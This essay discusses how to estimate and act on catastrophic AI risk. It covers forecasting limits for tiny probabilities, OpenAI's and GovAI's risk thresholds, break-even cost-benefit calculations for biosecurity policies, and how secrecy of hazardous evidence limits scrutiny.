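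A good forecasting record isn't enough to show that someone's estimates of tiny risks are accurate. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second greatly overstates every tiny risk, yet under a standard scoring rule it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably that the first was better. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to err on the high side.

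The essay's other main objection is political. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess does not meet this standard. They have in mind measures such as limits on open-weight models, which would burden particular companies and users.

Their objection is strongest against forecasts of losing control over AI, which is their main subject. Forecasts of attacks by people can draw on some similar events, including 13 plots by individuals to obtain biological agents, several centuries of epidemics and a great deal of cybercrime, and on a decent theory of how epidemics grow. But almost no events or theory support an estimate of the share of large attacks that would kill 800 million people, and the final figure depends on that share more than on anything else. The objection therefore applies to much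 of the total, even though it fails for several of the parts.

Critics of high estimates for biological extinction make a related point about the burden of proof. They argue that the published calculations do not outweigh the reasons many biosecurity and public health specialists have for doubting that such a catastrophe is likely soon. This is a fair challenge to models such as Millett and Snyder-Beattie's, in which each answer depends on at least one guess. But the claim that most specialists are sceptical also needs evidence, and nobody has surveyed a large representative group of them.

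Even people who give such figures may not trust them. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". He was talking about AI doom in general rather than AI-enabled attacks in particular. Readers can't check an estimate that rests only on one person's gut feeling.

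Refusing to estimate the probability doesn't avoid the decision about whether to act, because choosing to do nothing also implies a view of the odds. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the launch, but somebody still had to decide whether to go ahead.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, adds that describing a risk in words still implies a probability but hides it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers may take "negligible" to mean anything from 1% to one in a billion. Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, also thinks that numbers help people find out where they disagree. She imagines two people who put the existential risk from AI at one in a million and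 10%. The first sees a 1% chance of an AI-supported cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The second sees an 80% chance of the same attack and would hardly change their estimate of existential risk if it happened.

The example also contains a mistake that readers can find only because the estimates are given as numbers. Someone who sees a 1% chance of the attack, and would put the risk at one in a thousand if it happened, must already put the risk at no less than 1% of one in a thousand. That is one in 100,000, ten times the one in a million that the first person claims. A reader can run the same test on any conditional forecast.

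### Thresholds for action

To use an estimate, a decision-maker needs something to compare it with, but the obvious candidates measure different things. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. GovAI gives the threshold as $100 billion, and concludes that its AI scenario would meet it because it values 12,000 extra expected deaths a year at about that much.

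That comparison is flawed because the framework's threshold measures how bad an outcome would be, while GovAI's figure averages the deaths from a rare epidemic over many years in which nobody dies. An epidemic that kills a million people is severe by OpenAI's definition whether its annual chance is 1% or one in a billion. The framework requires a plausible causal pathway to the harm but sets no minimum probability.

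Under the framework, action depends on a model's capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means stronger safeguards. OpenAI didn't have to say how likely a catastrophe was, so it didn't need to estimate r and q, the hardest factors. But we can't tell from a capability threshold whether the benefits of the safeguards outweigh their downsides.

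OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In it, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons and cyberattacks, and applies safety margins before accepting a risk. Its description of how it accepts risks gives no maximum probability, so an outsider can't tell whether a given estimate would be low enough to accept.

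Companies can also move these lines. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The second model may well add little risk, but if every company reasons this way, only the first release counts as dangerous, however high the total risk becomes. In August 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

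The UK's National Risk Register compares very different hazards by likelihood and impact. GovAI expects its AI scenario to move epidemics caused by lone attackers into a more worrying category in the register. Sorting hazards into categories requires less precision than a cost-benefit calculation, but these estimates may not be precise enough even for that. For example, if the boundaries between likelihood bands were 0.2%, 1% and 5% a year, GovAI's central estimates of 0.15% and 1.05% would fall two bands apart, but the 90% range around the first would cover three bands and the range around the second would cover all four.

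Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, told MIT Sloan that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks at the 10% level as intolerable. That is surely right, but a stricter comparison has to use the same unit. If each of 400 nuclear plants is allowed one major accident in 100,000 years, the industry as a whole is allowed one every 250 years. An estimate for all uses of AI should be compared with the industry-wide figure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) concedes that arguments for the safety of AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

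A limit on each person's risk can fail to account for the scale of a collective disaster. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of losing a tenth of humanity gives the average person a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from it each year, which might be acceptable for people living near a factory. Across 8 billion people, however, that is 80,000 expected deaths a year. Ord and colleagues use 1,000 expected deaths as an illustrative limit for a collider. If the same limit applied to each year of AI-enabled attacks, the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people could be no higher than 1 in 800,000 a year.

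### When a wide range is enough

An estimate only has to be precise enough to choose between the available options. In the calculations from GovAI's model, the annual chance of a civilisation-scale attack, if AI passes the laboratory test, is between 1 in 95,000 and 1 in 1,300. The examples below count each death as a loss of $1 million, so 800 million deaths would be a loss of $800 trillion. GovAI's conversion implies a much higher value of roughly $8 million per death.

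Suppose a government could spend $1 billion a year on disease surveillance and protective equipment, and that this would cut the risk by a fifth. The break-even probability, at which the benefit equals the cost, is

$1 billion / (0.2 × $800 trillion) = 1 in 160,000

The whole range lies above this threshold. The programme prevents expected losses of between $1.7 billion and $123 billion a year, so the 70-fold uncertainty does not affect the choice.

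Someone who rejects the range altogether might still support the programme. COVID-19 caused about 16 million excess deaths in two years. If one such pandemic occurs each century and the programme prevents a twentieth of the deaths, that benefit alone is worth $8 billion a year. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies of this kind, which help across many possible levels of risk. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay about their later work, they have since proposed resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risk.

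Suppose the government could instead make a developer keep a model's weights closed for another year. This would also cut the risk by a fifth, but would cost users and companies $20 billion. The break-even probability rises to 1 in 8,000, which lies inside the range. The earlier calculation gave a point estimate above break-even, 1 in 4,000, if AI has passed GovAI's test, and one below it, 1 in 10,000, after allowing for a 70% chance that it hasn't. On the second estimate, the restriction prevents expected losses of only $16 billion, so the government should not impose it.

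A trial could change that decision. If it showed that AI had passed, the restriction would cost $20 billion and prevent expected losses of $40 billion. If it showed that AI had not, the risk would be about 1 in 23,000 and the restriction would clearly cost too much. A quick and accurate trial would be worth up to $6 billion, because it would offer a 30% chance of a $20 billion net gain.

The answer also depends on values. At GovAI's $8 million per death, the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 67,000, and the restriction is then justified across most of the range. Two ministers may therefore agree about the probability but disagree about the policy because their values differ.

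### Secrecy and scrutiny

Some of the evidence behind these estimates would help an attacker, such as which pathogens could cause an epidemic, how to make or obtain them, which orders would get past suppliers' checks, and which software flaws remain unpatched. Estimators have to withhold these details, but they can safely publish the number of people in each group, attempt rates, the chance of success for a whole stage, death tolls, and the formula that connects them.

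Secrecy weakens some inputs more than others. Anyone can use public statistics to dispute GovAI's count of biology PhDs. But GovAI's escalation probability depends on a 40% chance that at least one known pathogen would be suitable, and nobody can properly debate that figure in public without discussing candidate pathogens. OpenAI says that nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting.

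When access to the evidence is restricted, fewer people can find mistakes. Suppose an estimate starts with a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting it. After ten reviewers, the chance that a flaw remains is about 0.3%. If only two people have clearance to see the evidence, it is 4.9%. In the earlier example, the stated risk was one in a million, but the risk would be one in a thousand if the estimate were flawed. The overall risk would then be about 4 in a million with ten reviewers and 50 in a million with two, which is about 13 times as high.

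Estimators can allow some outside scrutiny even when they withhold evidence. GovAI put its model online so that readcan enter their own assumptions and see the result without learning anything about pathogens. A government could ask two cleared teams to estimate the secret inputs separately, then publish both sets of numbers without the reasons. It could also mark which inputs depend on withheld evidence and show how much the overall estimate changes when those inputs change. If a burdensome restriction is justified only at one value of a secret input, the people it affects have to take that value on trust.
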